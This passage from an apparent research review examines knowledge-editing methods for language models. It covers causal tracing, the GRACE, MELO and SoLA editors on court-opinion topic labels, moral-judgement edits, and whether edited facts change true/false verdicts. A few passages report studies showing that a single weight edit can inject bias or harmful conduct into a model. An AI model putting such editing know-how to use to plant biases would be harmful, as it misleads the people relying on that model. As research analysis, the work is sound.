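Some of the variations are doubtful. GPT-3 paraphrased the false statement "Tree kick ball" as "Tree was used to propel a ball", which isn't obviously false. The reasoning steps are mostly premises that support the correct verdict, such as "Oil is liquid, so it spreads over surface". A model could learn that soil absorbs oil without changing its judgements of those premises. The low scores on paraphrases and reasoning may therefore partly reflect problems with the test, though this explanation is weaker for the simple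 synonyms.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the causal tracing on statements they had successfully corrected. With noise on the verb, restoring the most effective vector at the verb's last token raised the probability of the correct label by 46.8 points in the verb-edited model, against 20.0 points in the fine-tuned model. They correctly present this as stronger localisation, but the edit created it, because writing a label into the layers that process the verb should make the label depend on the verb's vector, wherever the model stored the information before.

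### Larger models

Later studies edited common sense in larger models, but they mostly tested the text the models write instead of their True or False judgements. In *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024), the intended answers are phrases. When the question is what someone about to get married wants, for example, the intended answer is "live happily ever after". GPT-4 rated how close the edited model's answers came to the intended ones. MEMIT's efficacy was 45.6% on GPT-J and 42.9% on Llama 2 7B. A method that chose which layers to edit for each item, and edited attention as well as feed-forward layers, reached 60.3% and 62.2%.

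In *ConKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. A separate model called VERA scored the plausibility of statements that each model generated. GPT-4o then expanded the material for correction into more general and more specific versions, about 160,000 in all, and the researchers edited the models with MEMIT, ROME or GRACE. The edited models generated more plausible statements about events from a separate test set. The best edited model also improved on five commonsense question-answering benchmarks.

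This is better evidence of generalisation than the PEP3k scores, because the test events were not the edited ones. MEMIT was also less effective without the generalised versions, so they seem to help. But VERA both selected the errors and scored the results, so the scores could favour edits that match VERA's biases. Two human experts checked 200 generations and saw similar improvements, though they rated only statements that VERA had already passed. The study compares edited models only with unedited ones and has no prompting baseline, so a prompt containing some of GPT-4o's examples might have helped as much.

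### Does tracing show where to edit?

The case for locate-then-edit methods rests on the assumption that an answer is best changed where tracing locates it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit worked there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers.

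They also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation probably comes from the last layer, the only one they tried where ROME's average score was not above 96%. Still, tracing did no better when they measured success on paraphrases or neighbouring facts, or used other editing methods.

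Causal tracing might be better at predicting the success of edits other than inserting a false fact, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and restoring the answer that the model gives to a noisy prompt. They also trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which closely resembles causal tracing itself. Even on that task, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

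The plausibility study shows the same mismatch between the tracing peak and the best layers to edit. For edits at the object in GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, the tracing effect peaked at layer 12, but the best edit used layers 3 to 5. Gupta and colleagues found that edit only because they had noticed a smaller early peak and added the first layers to their search. For the verb, the effect peaked at layer 5 and the best edit used layers 6 to 8, so tracing was a reasonable guide to where to start. There was a mismatch in the free-text study too, where tracing found commonsense knowledge in most attention layers, but leaving those layers unedited lowered efficacy by only 1.8 points.

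Newer experiments mostly support the sceptics, with some exceptions. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that one fixed layer per model often works nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each item. On a set of biographies, edits to Gemma 3 12B succeeded 68% of the time at the layer chosen by tracing and 85% at the best fixed layer. Datta and colleagues also found a less compute-intensive way to choose a layer. They compare the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer and pick the layer where the two agree most strongly. This method usually beat tracing, although tracing beat a random choice.

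Park and Jo found that the relationship between tracing effects and edit success varied among diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success followed almost the same pattern across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but in Dream they diverged. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

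The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the prompt's wording. In tests with *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, different wordings placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20. A classifier has to handle many wordings, so a layer chosen from one of them is an unreliable basis for an edit.

The kind of knowledge may matter as well. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found the strongest effects in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances. Plausibility verdicts also depended on earlier layers than facts did. Both results are consistent with general knowledge sitting in early layers, but the models and tasks differ, and a tracing peak is weak evidence of where to edit.

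A successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a fact, and the same seems to hold for truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units within attention layers). With a simple editing method, the heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones worked much better than random heads. Once they optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well, and both sets came close to the results of fine-tuning across all the attention layers. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective on their own. Truthfulness resembles a plausibility judgement more than it resembles an individual fact, so the success of edits in GPT-2's early layers is weak evidence of where the model stores its common sense.

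## Updating the topic labels of court opinions

The plausibility edits corrected a classifier's mistakes under a fixed rule, but the rule itself can also change. For example, an opinion about picketing might count as "Unions" under one scheme and "Economic Activity" under another. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, built an editing task called SCOTUS around such changes. A classifier sorts US Supreme Court opinions by topic and receives corrections one at a time. With their editor, GRACE, the classifier retained most of the corrections but seems to have learned little about the new rule.

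### Earlier edits to fact-checking labels

Some of the first research on knowledge editing dealt with classification. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, to classify short claims from the FEVER dataset as true or false. They then trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to convert a claim and a new label into a change to BERT's weights. Each edit reversed one of BERT's predictions, whether or not it had been correct.

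| Method | Edited verdicts reversed | Other verdicts kept | Rewordings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 87.0% | 95.6% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 98.6% | 95.3% |

Accuracy on the test set fell by less than 1% for every version of KnowledgeEditor in the table. But even with the best version, a single edit changed about 1.4% of the other verdicts, mostly on claims where the model was uncertain. Hundreds of such edits in a row could do a lot of damage.

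*Fast Model Editing at Scale* tested MEND on FEVER with random new labels. MEND succeeded on more than 99% of edits and rewordings, but an editor that did nothing would score about 50%, because a random label matches the current verdict half the time. The same paper tested a much simpler editor, which saved a vector for each edited claim and gave the saved label to any new claim within a fixed distance of that vector. This editor succeeded 96% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. Halving the distance cut success to 70%, while doubling it raised success above 99% but lowered accuracy on other claims by 25 points.

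*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sets a harder task in which the edit is a piece of evidence instead of a label. For example, given evidence that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases on 23 March 2020, the model should classify as true the claim that Idaho had fewer than 70 before 24 March. The paper's editor, SERAC, stores the evidence. One small network predicts whether the evidence is relevant to a new claim, and another uses the evidence and the claim to classify the claim as true or false.

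*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), which also used FEVER, had already reported trouble with updating several beliefs in sequence. Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted a test with long sequences of edits and with real mistakes instead of random labels.

### Old and new topics

The classifier was a BERT model with 110 million parameters, trained on about 7,400 opinions from 1946 to 1982. Another 914 opinions, from 1982 to 1991, were used to test whether it kept its old behaviour. The corrections came from 931 opinions dated 1991 to 2009.

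Annotation guidelines shift over such a long period, and Hartvigsen and colleagues exaggerated the shift by merging topics in the training labels. They moved First Amendment and Due Process cases into Civil Rights, and Unions cases into Economic Activity, which reduced 14 topics to 11. The later cases kept their original labels, which separate topics that the classifier had learned as one.

Splitting topics is harder than merging them. If the new rule had merged two topics, a short program could have renamed the classifier's outputs. Separating First Amendment cases from the rest of Civil Rights requires rereading the opinions.

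The classifier scored 99% on its original data and 55% on the later cases, but the rule change may explain only part of this drop. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe the 99% in one place as the score on the training set and in another as the score on the 1982–1991 cases. If they relabelled only the training set, a classifier that followed its training would get the First Amendment cases of 1982–1991 wrong, and 99% would be almost impossible. Either they relabelled those cases too, or they measured the 99% on opinions the model had trained on. If they measured it on training opinions, the drop also includes the usual gap in accuracy between texts a model has trained on and new ones.

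### How GRACE stores a correction

GRACE leaves BERT's weights unchanged and attaches a table of corrections, called a codebook, to the second-to-last layer. Each entry has three parts:

- The *key* is the vector that represented a misclassified opinion as it entered the layer.
- The *value* is a vector that replaces the layer's output.
- The *radius* is the distance from the key within which the entry applies.

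For every opinion, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the opinion lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output, and the rest of the model uses it to predict a topic. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. An entry therefore has no effect outside its radius, unlike the event experts in C2EFND, which can affect any query.

When the model gets a topic wrong, the response depends on the distance to the nearest key:

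1. If the distance is greater than the key's radius plus a starting radius (1.0 for this task), GRACE adds an entry. Gradient descent adjusts the new value, for up to 100 steps, until the model gives the right topic.
2. If the key is closer and has the same topic, GRACE increases its radius by the starting radius and adds nothing.
3. If the key is closer and has a different topic, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

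Suppose each opinion's vector is a single number and the original classifier labels three opinions Civil Rights: a newspaper case at 0, a protest case at 1.6 and a school segregation case at 1.2. Under the new rule, the newspaper and protest cases belong to First Amendment.

The newspaper case comes first and gets an entry with a radius of 1. The protest case is 1.6 away from it, outside that radius, so the model still labels it Civil Rights. Because 1.6 is less than 1 + 1 and the topics match, the correction increases the radius to 2. The segregation case, 1.2 away from the newspaper case, now falls inside the radius, so the model labels it First Amendment, although the original classifier would have labeled it correctly. Correcting this error adds a Civil Rights entry for the segregation case and sets both radii to 0.6.

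The protest case is now only 0.4 from the Civil Rights key, so it gets its old, wrong label again. One correction caused a new error, and fixing that error undid the correction to the protest case.

### Corrected cases and new ones

Hartvigsen and colleagues ran the 931 later opinions through the model in sequence and edited the model each time it made an error. They then measured its accuracy on the original cases and on the earlier corrections.

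| Editor | Original cases | Corrected cases | Edits made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 52% | 415 |
| Fine-tuning, with periodic retraining on past corrections | 67% | 83% | 403 |
| MEND | 19% | 27% | 672 |
| GRACE | 81% | 82% | 381 |

GRACE has the best balance, but some of the other methods were at a disadvantage. MEND normally needs a separate set of training edits, which this test didn't allow. The fine-tuning versions were trained on one error at a time, the practice that Yang and colleagues blamed for fine-tuning's poor reputation. Periodic retraining used only past corrections. Mixing in some of the original opinions would have made it a stronger baseline, although in this task the editor no longer has access to them.

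The best test of whether the classifier learned the new rule would be its accuracy on later cases that the editor hadn't yet corrected. The table doesn't give this, but the number of edits allows a rough estimate. At 55% accuracy, the unedited model would have made about 419 errors on the 931 opinions. GRACE made 381 edits. If every error led to one edit, the model's accuracy with GRACE on opinions it was seeing for the first time was about 59%, only 4 points better than without editing.

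GRACE needed only 252 keys for its 381 edits, or 1.51 edits per key. An edit joins an existing key only when the model has made another error near that key, so this ratio shows that errors of the same kind cluster together. Hartvigsen and colleagues are more optimistic and take it as a sign of significant generalisation, but the number of errors prevented is a better measure of that.

The entries affected older cases much more. GRACE can't change the topic of an opinion outside every entry's radius, so a fall from 99% to 81% on the original cases would mean that about 165 of the 914 fell inside one and were then marked wrong. But if these cases carry the merged labels, a 1985 free speech case that the edited model moves to First Amendment counts as an error, even though the new rule puts it there.

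### MELO and semantic routing

Two later editors improved both scores.

| Editor | Original cases | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 81% | 82% |
| MELO | 96% | 92% |
| SoLA | 97% | 95% |

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced GRACE's stored values with small LoRA blocks in the last three layers of BERT. It trains a separate block on each batch of corrections. MELO groups similar corrections into clusters, each with a centre and a radius, and when an opinion falls inside a cluster, it activates the block of the closest stored correction. If a same-topic correction falls just outside a cluster, MELO increases the radius only enough to include it, which in the example above would have meant 1.6 instead of 2. If a correction has a different topic, MELO shrinks the old cluster and deletes any earlier corrections left outside.

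The comparison between MELO and GRACE is not quite like for like. MELO learns corrections in batches, while GRACE learns them one at a time. Yu and colleagues also probably copied their figures for GRACE and MEND from Hartvigsen and colleagues, since the two sets match exactly.

In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (March 2026), Luo, Ran and colleagues introduced SoLA, which trains a separate LoRA module for each edit, then freezes the module and its key. They had found that MELO's cluster centres move as corrections arrive. The more often the centres moved, the more often MELO activated the wrong block, and accuracy fell on both sets of cases. SoLA runs a module only when the input is within 0.01 of that module's fixed key.

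The column headings in Luo and colleagues' main comparison seem to be swapped, since GRACE's and MELO's scores appear under the opposite headings in the original papers. In Luo and colleagues' follow-up tests, SoLA scored 95% on corrected cases and 97% on original ones, as in the table here. They chose the size of the LoRA modules using the same task, and neighbouring sizes scored 91% or 92% on corrected cases. SoLA's small lead over MELO could therefore partly reflect this choice.

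Removing an edit from SoLA only requires deleting its key. The module then no longer runs, so the model returns to its original answer. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on five edited factual questions. They deleted the keys for four of the edits, and the fifth edit kept working. One of the deleted edits had changed the model's answer about the constellation of the star Nu Cancri from Hydra to Cancer, and deleting its key brought back Hydra.

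Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that deleting codebook entries undoes GRACE's edits, although the SoLA paper describes its own method as the first reversible one. SoLA's reversal is more precise because its edits don't share keys or alter each other, so deleting one leaves the rest as they were. In the example with three opinions, deleting GRACE's Civil Rights entry wouldn't restore the newspaper entry's radius from 0.6 to 2, so the protest case would still get the wrong label.

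This precision probably limits generalisation. Distances in different models and layers aren't directly comparable, but a threshold of 0.01 is likely to exclude almost every opinion that isn't nearly identical to a corrected one. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report accuracy on later opinions before correcting them. An editor that keeps the old rule and adds exceptions should score highly on both original and corrected cases. If the relabelled topics make up a fair share of the original cases, an editor that taught the model the new rule couldn't score 97% on those cases.

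These editors can appear to generalise better on other tasks. In their MELO test, Yu and colleagues report that GRACE scored 94% on unseen rewordings of factual questions, compared with the 0.4% that Wang and colleagues reported in *EasyEdit*. One likely reason is that the edits in the MELO test already included other rewordings of the same questions, giving the codebook several chances to cover each one. A new court opinion, by contrast, is a different case with its own facts.

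### The missing comparison with prompting

All three editors were applied to BERT for the SCOTUS task. BERT can't learn a task from examples in its input as a generative model can, so the results provide no evidence about whether editing is better than prompting.

Researchers have tested later editors on generative models, but not on this task. Luo and colleagues used SoLA to correct factual errors in Llama 3 8B and two other models of similar size, and measured how probable the corrected text became. They compared SoLA only with other forms of training and editing. *LOKI* (2026) tests sequential edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B on factual questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the SCOTUS task on a generative model with a prompted baseline.

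One way to teach the corrected labels through prompting is to retrieve the corrected opinions most similar to the new one and put them in the prompt with their topics. This resembles GRACE's search for the nearest key, but GRACE imposes the stored correction, whereas a prompted model can compare the new opinion with the retrieved ones and judge whether they differ in a way that affects the topic. Full opinions are long, so a prompt containing eight of them would be expensive.

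The other option is to state the new rule. Rules for the three relabelled topics would take a few lines, such as "Label free speech cases First Amendment, not Civil Rights", and a capable model could apply them to opinions that nobody had corrected. The real changes in annotation practice since 1946 may be harder to state, and for those, corrected examples could be worth the extra length.

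## Changing moral judgements

Two studies of moral judgements compare editing with prompting, a comparison the court-topic task lacked. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) found that the best parameter edit beat in-context editing, but ROME did worse than in-context editing overall. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that ROME and fine-tuning both beat in-context editing, though it used a weaker form of in-context editing.

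### Replacing one judgement with another

CounterMoral contains over 1,200 edits written by GPT-4. Each has an action, a verb phrase, the usual judgement and an unusual one to replace it. For example, "Confessing to a mistake" normally "demonstrates" "accountability", and the edit changes the last word to "self-incrimination". Ripa and Davies chose unusual judgements, reasoning that models already give the usual ones and that moving a model away from them is a harder test. The edits fall under four ethical theories: deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by their effects on well-being), virtue ethics (by the character they show) and care ethics (by how they serve relationships).

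Every edit comes with 30 test prompts. One edit changes the completion of "Stealing from a store is seen as" from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". Ten of its prompts reword the action, as in "Shoplifting from a retail outlet is seen as", and ten reword the verb phrase. The other ten describe different acts, such as tax evasion, to which the old judgement should still apply.

Ripa and Davies tested five methods on GPT-2 XL, including SERAC, which keeps its edits outside the model, and Zheng and colleagues' in-context method, which puts demonstrations in the prompt. The table gives averages over the 1,200 more specific actions.

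| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded action | Reworded verb phrase | Probability change on other acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

Averaged over both kinds of rewording, LoRA scores about 0.90, SERAC 0.74, in-context editing 0.69 and ROME 0.53. LoRA's lead over in-context editing comes almost entirely from the verb phrases. On reworded actions the two score similarly, and under utilitarianism in-context editing scores higher (0.93 to 0.86).

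ROME ties the new judgement to the last token of the action, so the edit often fails to apply when the action is reworded, much as the verb edits in the plausibility study failed to apply to synonyms.

In-context editing has the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain. Its "retain" demonstrations teach the model to keep the old answer when the subject changes, so one would expect the method to do worst on reworded actions. Ripa and Davies used default settings and an example-finder trained on factual edits, so the demonstrations were probably about facts. Moral demonstrations might have worked better.

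Ripa and Davies conclude that editing methods generally outperform fine-tuning, but this holds only for the constrained version, which Yang and colleagues found to be badly implemented. LoRA, which is also fine-tuning but of added weights, ranked first. Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's success could mean moral reasoning is more spread out in the model than facts are. That is possible, but given Hase and colleagues' results on facts, LoRA's success is weak evidence for it.

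A smaller test applied ROME to Llama 2 7B, with 30 broad actions per theory. Llama 2 scored 0.47 on reworded actions, compared with 0.30 for GPT-2 XL. Ripa and Davies describe the larger model as generally better at both kinds of rewording, but it scored slightly lower on verb phrases (0.81 against 0.83) and was behind GPT-2 XL under three of the four theories.

They also used MEMIT to make 300 edits at once in GPT-2 XL. It scored 0.93 on the edited prompts, 0.26 on reworded actions and 0.80 on reworded verb phrases, so making the edits together reduced performance only slightly compared with ROME's single edits. These edits have many different target phrases, so they may conflict less than edits to true-or-false labels would.

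This work began as an honours project at Carleton University, *Editing Morals in Language Models* (2024), and uses GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. EasyEdit, the toolkit used for the edits, had computational bugs in its versions of ROME and MEMIT until November 2024, and the CounterMoral scores may predate the fix. The ranking of methods is therefore tentative, especially ROME's place in it.

### How little a high score requires

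Ripa and Davies define their main score as how often the new judgement becomes the model's top prediction. Some edits must have received partial credit, because the reported spread is too small for an all-or-nothing score. If fine-tuning had fully succeeded on 63% of edits and failed on the rest, the standard deviation would be √(0.63 × 0.37) = 0.48, but they report 0.39.

EasyEdit's original scoring method would give partial credit. It checks the answer one token at a time and supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. A model given "self-incrim" can complete the word without classifying confession any differently than before. If a target phrase has four tokens and the unedited model can predict only the last one, it scores 0.25. The CounterMoral results don't include the unedited model, so it's hard to know how much of ROME's 0.27 on reworded actions comes from the edit.

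The locality scores are even less informative, although they look excellent. Ripa and Davies first checked whether the model's answers about other acts stayed the same, and every method scored perfectly. They then measured the change in the judgement's probability instead, which was tiny. But if "criminal activity" starts with a probability of 0.002, it can fall by at most 0.002, even if the edit reduces it to zero.

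This seems to have happened. In a separate check, Ripa and Davies compared the probabilities of the old and new judgements before editing. The gap was largest for utilitarianism and close to zero for care and virtue ethics. The locality scores follow the same order, with the largest changes under utilitarianism and almost none under the other two. A likely reason is that GPT-2 XL rarely produced either judgement for many of these actions. If so, many edits inserted a phrase where the model had no firm judgement to overturn, which is much less than altering what Ripa and Davies call its "moral outlook".

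Some of the targets wouldn't reverse a moral judgement anyway. One edit changes the stated effect of funding wildlife conservation from "protects biodiversity" to "protects tourism", and both can be true.

*Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024) found that edits to Llama 2 7B depended similarly on exact wording. Single edits with ROME, MEMIT and MEND made an unbiased sentence more probable than a stereotyped one over 90% of the time, but they had much less effect on paraphrases of the unbiased sentence. In-context editing disturbed the model's knowledge more than the other methods did. Its accuracy on the knowledge test was 74.3%, compared with more than 97% for most of the others. In-context editing also had the largest side effects in CounterMoral, though they were small.

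### Editing a behaviour or a judgement

Huang and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a set of 1,001 moral scenarios, and used it to test newer models. They represent an edit as replacing o with o* in (s, r, o). In a *behaviour edit*, s is a situation and o is what the model would do in it. In a *judgement edit*, s is an act and o is a verdict on it.

In one scenario, a student discusses who did what in a group project. A behaviour edit changes the model's answer to "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?", for instance from exaggerating its own part to crediting its teammates. A judgement edit would instead change the model's verdict on the student's exaggeration from acceptable to wrong.

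| Tier | Scenarios | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, moral sensitivity | Everyday social norms | Judgement |
| 2, moral judgement | Short ethics cases and scenes from text games | Judgement |
| 2, moral judgement | Clear-cut choices | Behaviour |
| 3, moral agency | Ambiguous dilemmas | Behaviour |

"Behaviour" here means what the model writes that it would do. Nobody gave the models tools or watched them act.

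The main charts cover five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Huang and colleagues report efficacy in bar charts without exact figures, but at all three tiers ROME and masked fine-tuning, which trains only on the answer, produced the intended response more reliably than in-context editing. LoRA, MEMIT and GRACE did about as well in additional tests. Behaviour and judgement edits both worked well, but they used different scenarios, so the study can't show which type is easier.

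In-context editing was at a disadvantage for two reasons. Huang and colleagues included no demonstrations, whereas Ripa and Davies did, and the models resisted some prompts. In proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't edit, in-context edits succeeded far more often when the requested behaviour was ethical. Newer models with stronger reasoning, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were especially resistant to unethical requests. The standards that a model learned in training can work against a prompt, while a weight change can alter the response directly.

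Models seem less resistant to edits that correct facts. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in-context editing and GRACE had the highest efficacy of seven methods at correcting factual errors, ahead of ROME and fine-tuning. In-context editing also did relatively well on locality, unlike in the debiasing study. Whether a weight edit works better than a prompted one therefore depends on the content of the edit, and probably on how carefully the prompt is written.

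Efficacy scores for edits towards good conduct also need a baseline, because most models would already credit their teammates without being edited. Unless the test includes only scenarios where the model originally chose badly, an edit that changed nothing would get an efficacy score equal to the unedited model's accuracy.

Neither study tests whether in-context learning can teach a moral standard, for example by including several judged cases or the standard itself in the prompt before asking about a new case.

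### One edit, many changed answers

Moral accuracy is the measure that comes closest to testing a standard on new cases. Huang and colleagues made a single edit, then measured how often the model gave the approved answer across many other scenarios. Accuracy shifted widely at every tier, and more after ROME or masked fine-tuning than after in-context editing. Edits can improve or worsen a model's conduct, but the main chart of these wider shifts covers only harmful edits. Among the ethical categories, justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing and deontology the least.

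The approved answer is debatable in the third tier. In one dilemma, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can't speak, and the benchmark counts refusal as correct. Before any editing, accuracy was lowest on third-tier dilemmas. Huang and colleagues attribute this to greater complexity, but disagreement with debatable labels would also lower accuracy.

Ripa and Davies would count this kind of shift as damage. If an edit about shoplifting also changed the judgement on tax evasion, their locality score would get worse. Huang and colleagues present the wide shift as evidence that editing can steer a model's overall morality, but it is a failure by their own formal definition, which requires the edited model to answer every input outside the edit exactly as before.

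There is a reasonable case that the model learned something general, because editing had little effect on its other abilities. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 62.2% before editing and between 61.0% and 62.0% afterwards. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 85.2% before and at least 84.5% afterwards. (The study also reports 99.6% on school maths problems before editing, which is suspiciously high for this model, so that test may not have been sensitive to damage.) An edit that simply broke the model should have lowered these scores too. Instead, the change seems concentrated in moral questions, as it would be if the edit had changed the model's broad disposition to behave well or badly.

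But one case can't specify a principle. Crediting teammates is consistent with "be honest", "be generous" and "never praise yourself", which give different answers in other cases. The edit could also change the model's answers without teaching it any principle, and overall accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose 100 other scenarios are evenly split between acceptable and wrong acts, and the unedited model judges 90 correctly. If the edit makes it answer "acceptable" every time, accuracy falls to 50% without any new principle. Accuracy far below 50% would rule out a constant answer, but the model could have simply learned to reverse its verdicts, as the fine-tuned GPT-2 largely did on plausibility.

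Spillover in other studies looks more like poor locality. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) tested constrained fine-tuning, MEMIT and MEND and found that edited models had significant trouble retaining accurate knowledge about Asian, African and Middle Eastern subjects, which didn't follow from any principle in the edits. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that using ROME to add one gender-biased sentence to Llama 3 8B also raised measured bias about race, religion and sexual orientation. This result is more ambiguous, because the model could also have learned a general tendency to stereotype.

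Poor locality is the safer interpretation for now, because it assumes nothing about what the model understood. However, scores on general tests stayed stable, so the spillover seems partly specific to moral topics, and "damage" may be too crude a word for it.

A better test would use cases where the candidate principles lead to different judgements. After editing a model to favour crediting teammates, the researchers could ask it about a teammate who did no work. A model that had learned to praise others would still credit that person, but one that had learned honesty would not. Asking non-moral questions in the same format, such as which of two routes is shorter, would also show whether the edit had changed the model's preference for a particular answer word or letter.

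## Whether edited facts change true-or-false verdicts

An editor could change the fact behind a verdict instead of changing the verdict directly. A model taught that the mayor of Port Ellery is still in office should reject the claim that the mayor resigned, even if nobody has labelled that claim. This works only if the model uses edited facts when it judges statements. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine locate-then-edit methods and found that edited models often completed a sentence with the new answer but classified the same sentence as false.

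### Completing a sentence and judging it

The nine methods are MEMIT and eight others that solve similar equations, including AlphaEdit and EMMET. Liu and colleagues applied each to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. Two of the datasets, Multi-CounterFact and Wiki-CounterFact (WCF), supply false facts to insert. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. ZsRE supplies questions with answers, and MQuAKE supplies facts for multi-step questions.

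The researchers first had the model complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and counted a success only if the output matched "English" exactly. Then they gave it the whole statement, told it to act as a strict fact-checker and asked it to reply with only "True" or "False". The table shows the results for MEMIT.

| Dataset | Qwen, completed with new answer | Qwen, judged true | Llama, completed with new answer | Llama, judged true |
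|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% | 98.2% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% | 95.4% | 64.4% |
| WCF | 58.0% | 13.6% | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% | 96.7% | 32.8% |

The other methods did about as badly on Qwen. Across all nine methods, Qwen judged 27% to 37% of statements true on Multi-CounterFact, 46% to 55% on ZsRE and 13% to 19% on WCF. On MQuAKE, the share was between 12% and 16% for seven methods.

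The remaining two MQuAKE results for Qwen look unreliable. AlphaEdit scores 14.2% on completions and 16.8% on verdicts. These are exactly the WCF verdict scores of AdaEdit and AlphaEdit, so someone may have copied them into the wrong place. EMMET scores 38.2% on completions and 74.1% on verdicts, and its verdict score is more than four times as high as any other method's.

Liu and colleagues report that every method scored significantly lower on verdicts than on completions, but AlphaEdit was an exception with Llama on WCF. After AlphaEdit, Llama completed 65.4% of the sentences with the new answer and judged 65.8% of the statements true. On Multi-CounterFact, AlphaEdit also had the best verdict score with Llama, at 76.5%, but scored only 31.2% with Qwen. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

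### How the verdict score works

The two percentages cover different sets of items. Liu and colleagues excluded a statement from the verdict score if the unedited model didn't answer "True" or "False", or if the model judged it true both before and after editing.

Suppose the unedited model calls 80 of 100 statements false and 20 true. After editing, it accepts 30 of the 80 and still accepts 12 of the 20. The score excludes those 12, so it is 30/88, or 34%, although the model now accepts 42 of the 100 statements. The exclusion can therefore make the gap look larger than it is, by an amount that depends on how many statements the model accepted before editing.

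The rule also has the advantage that an edit with no effect would score 0%, because every statement would either stay rejected or be excluded. MEMIT's 37.3% therefore reflects real changes in verdicts, though the score is disappointing.

A more serious weakness is that every test statement should be judged true after the edit, so a model that had started to answer "True" to everything would score 100%. That might explain EMMET's odd result on MQuAKE, though nobody seems to have checked. Testing two more statements per edit would show whether it does. For example, the model should reject "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French" after the edit, and it should reject the same statement with "Spanish" both before and after the edit.

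The low scores could also reflect damage from making 2,000 edits. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) found that 1,000 edits can make a model worse at deciding which documents to believe, even about unedited facts. Testing the edited models on unrelated statements would help show whether the low scores come from this damage or from individual edits failing.

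### Adding "not"

Liu and colleagues also tested whether edited models take account of negation. They made some edits with positive sentences ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English") and others with negative ones ("is not English"), then asked the model to complete the sentence after either "is" or "is not". The table shows how often Llama produced the target word ("English" in this example) after MEMIT edits.

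| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| WCF | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |

On Multi-CounterFact, a model that had learned that Darrieux's mother tongue is English still completed "is not" with the target word, "English", 69.4% of the time. A high score is good when the edit and the test match, but it is bad here because "English" contradicts the edit.

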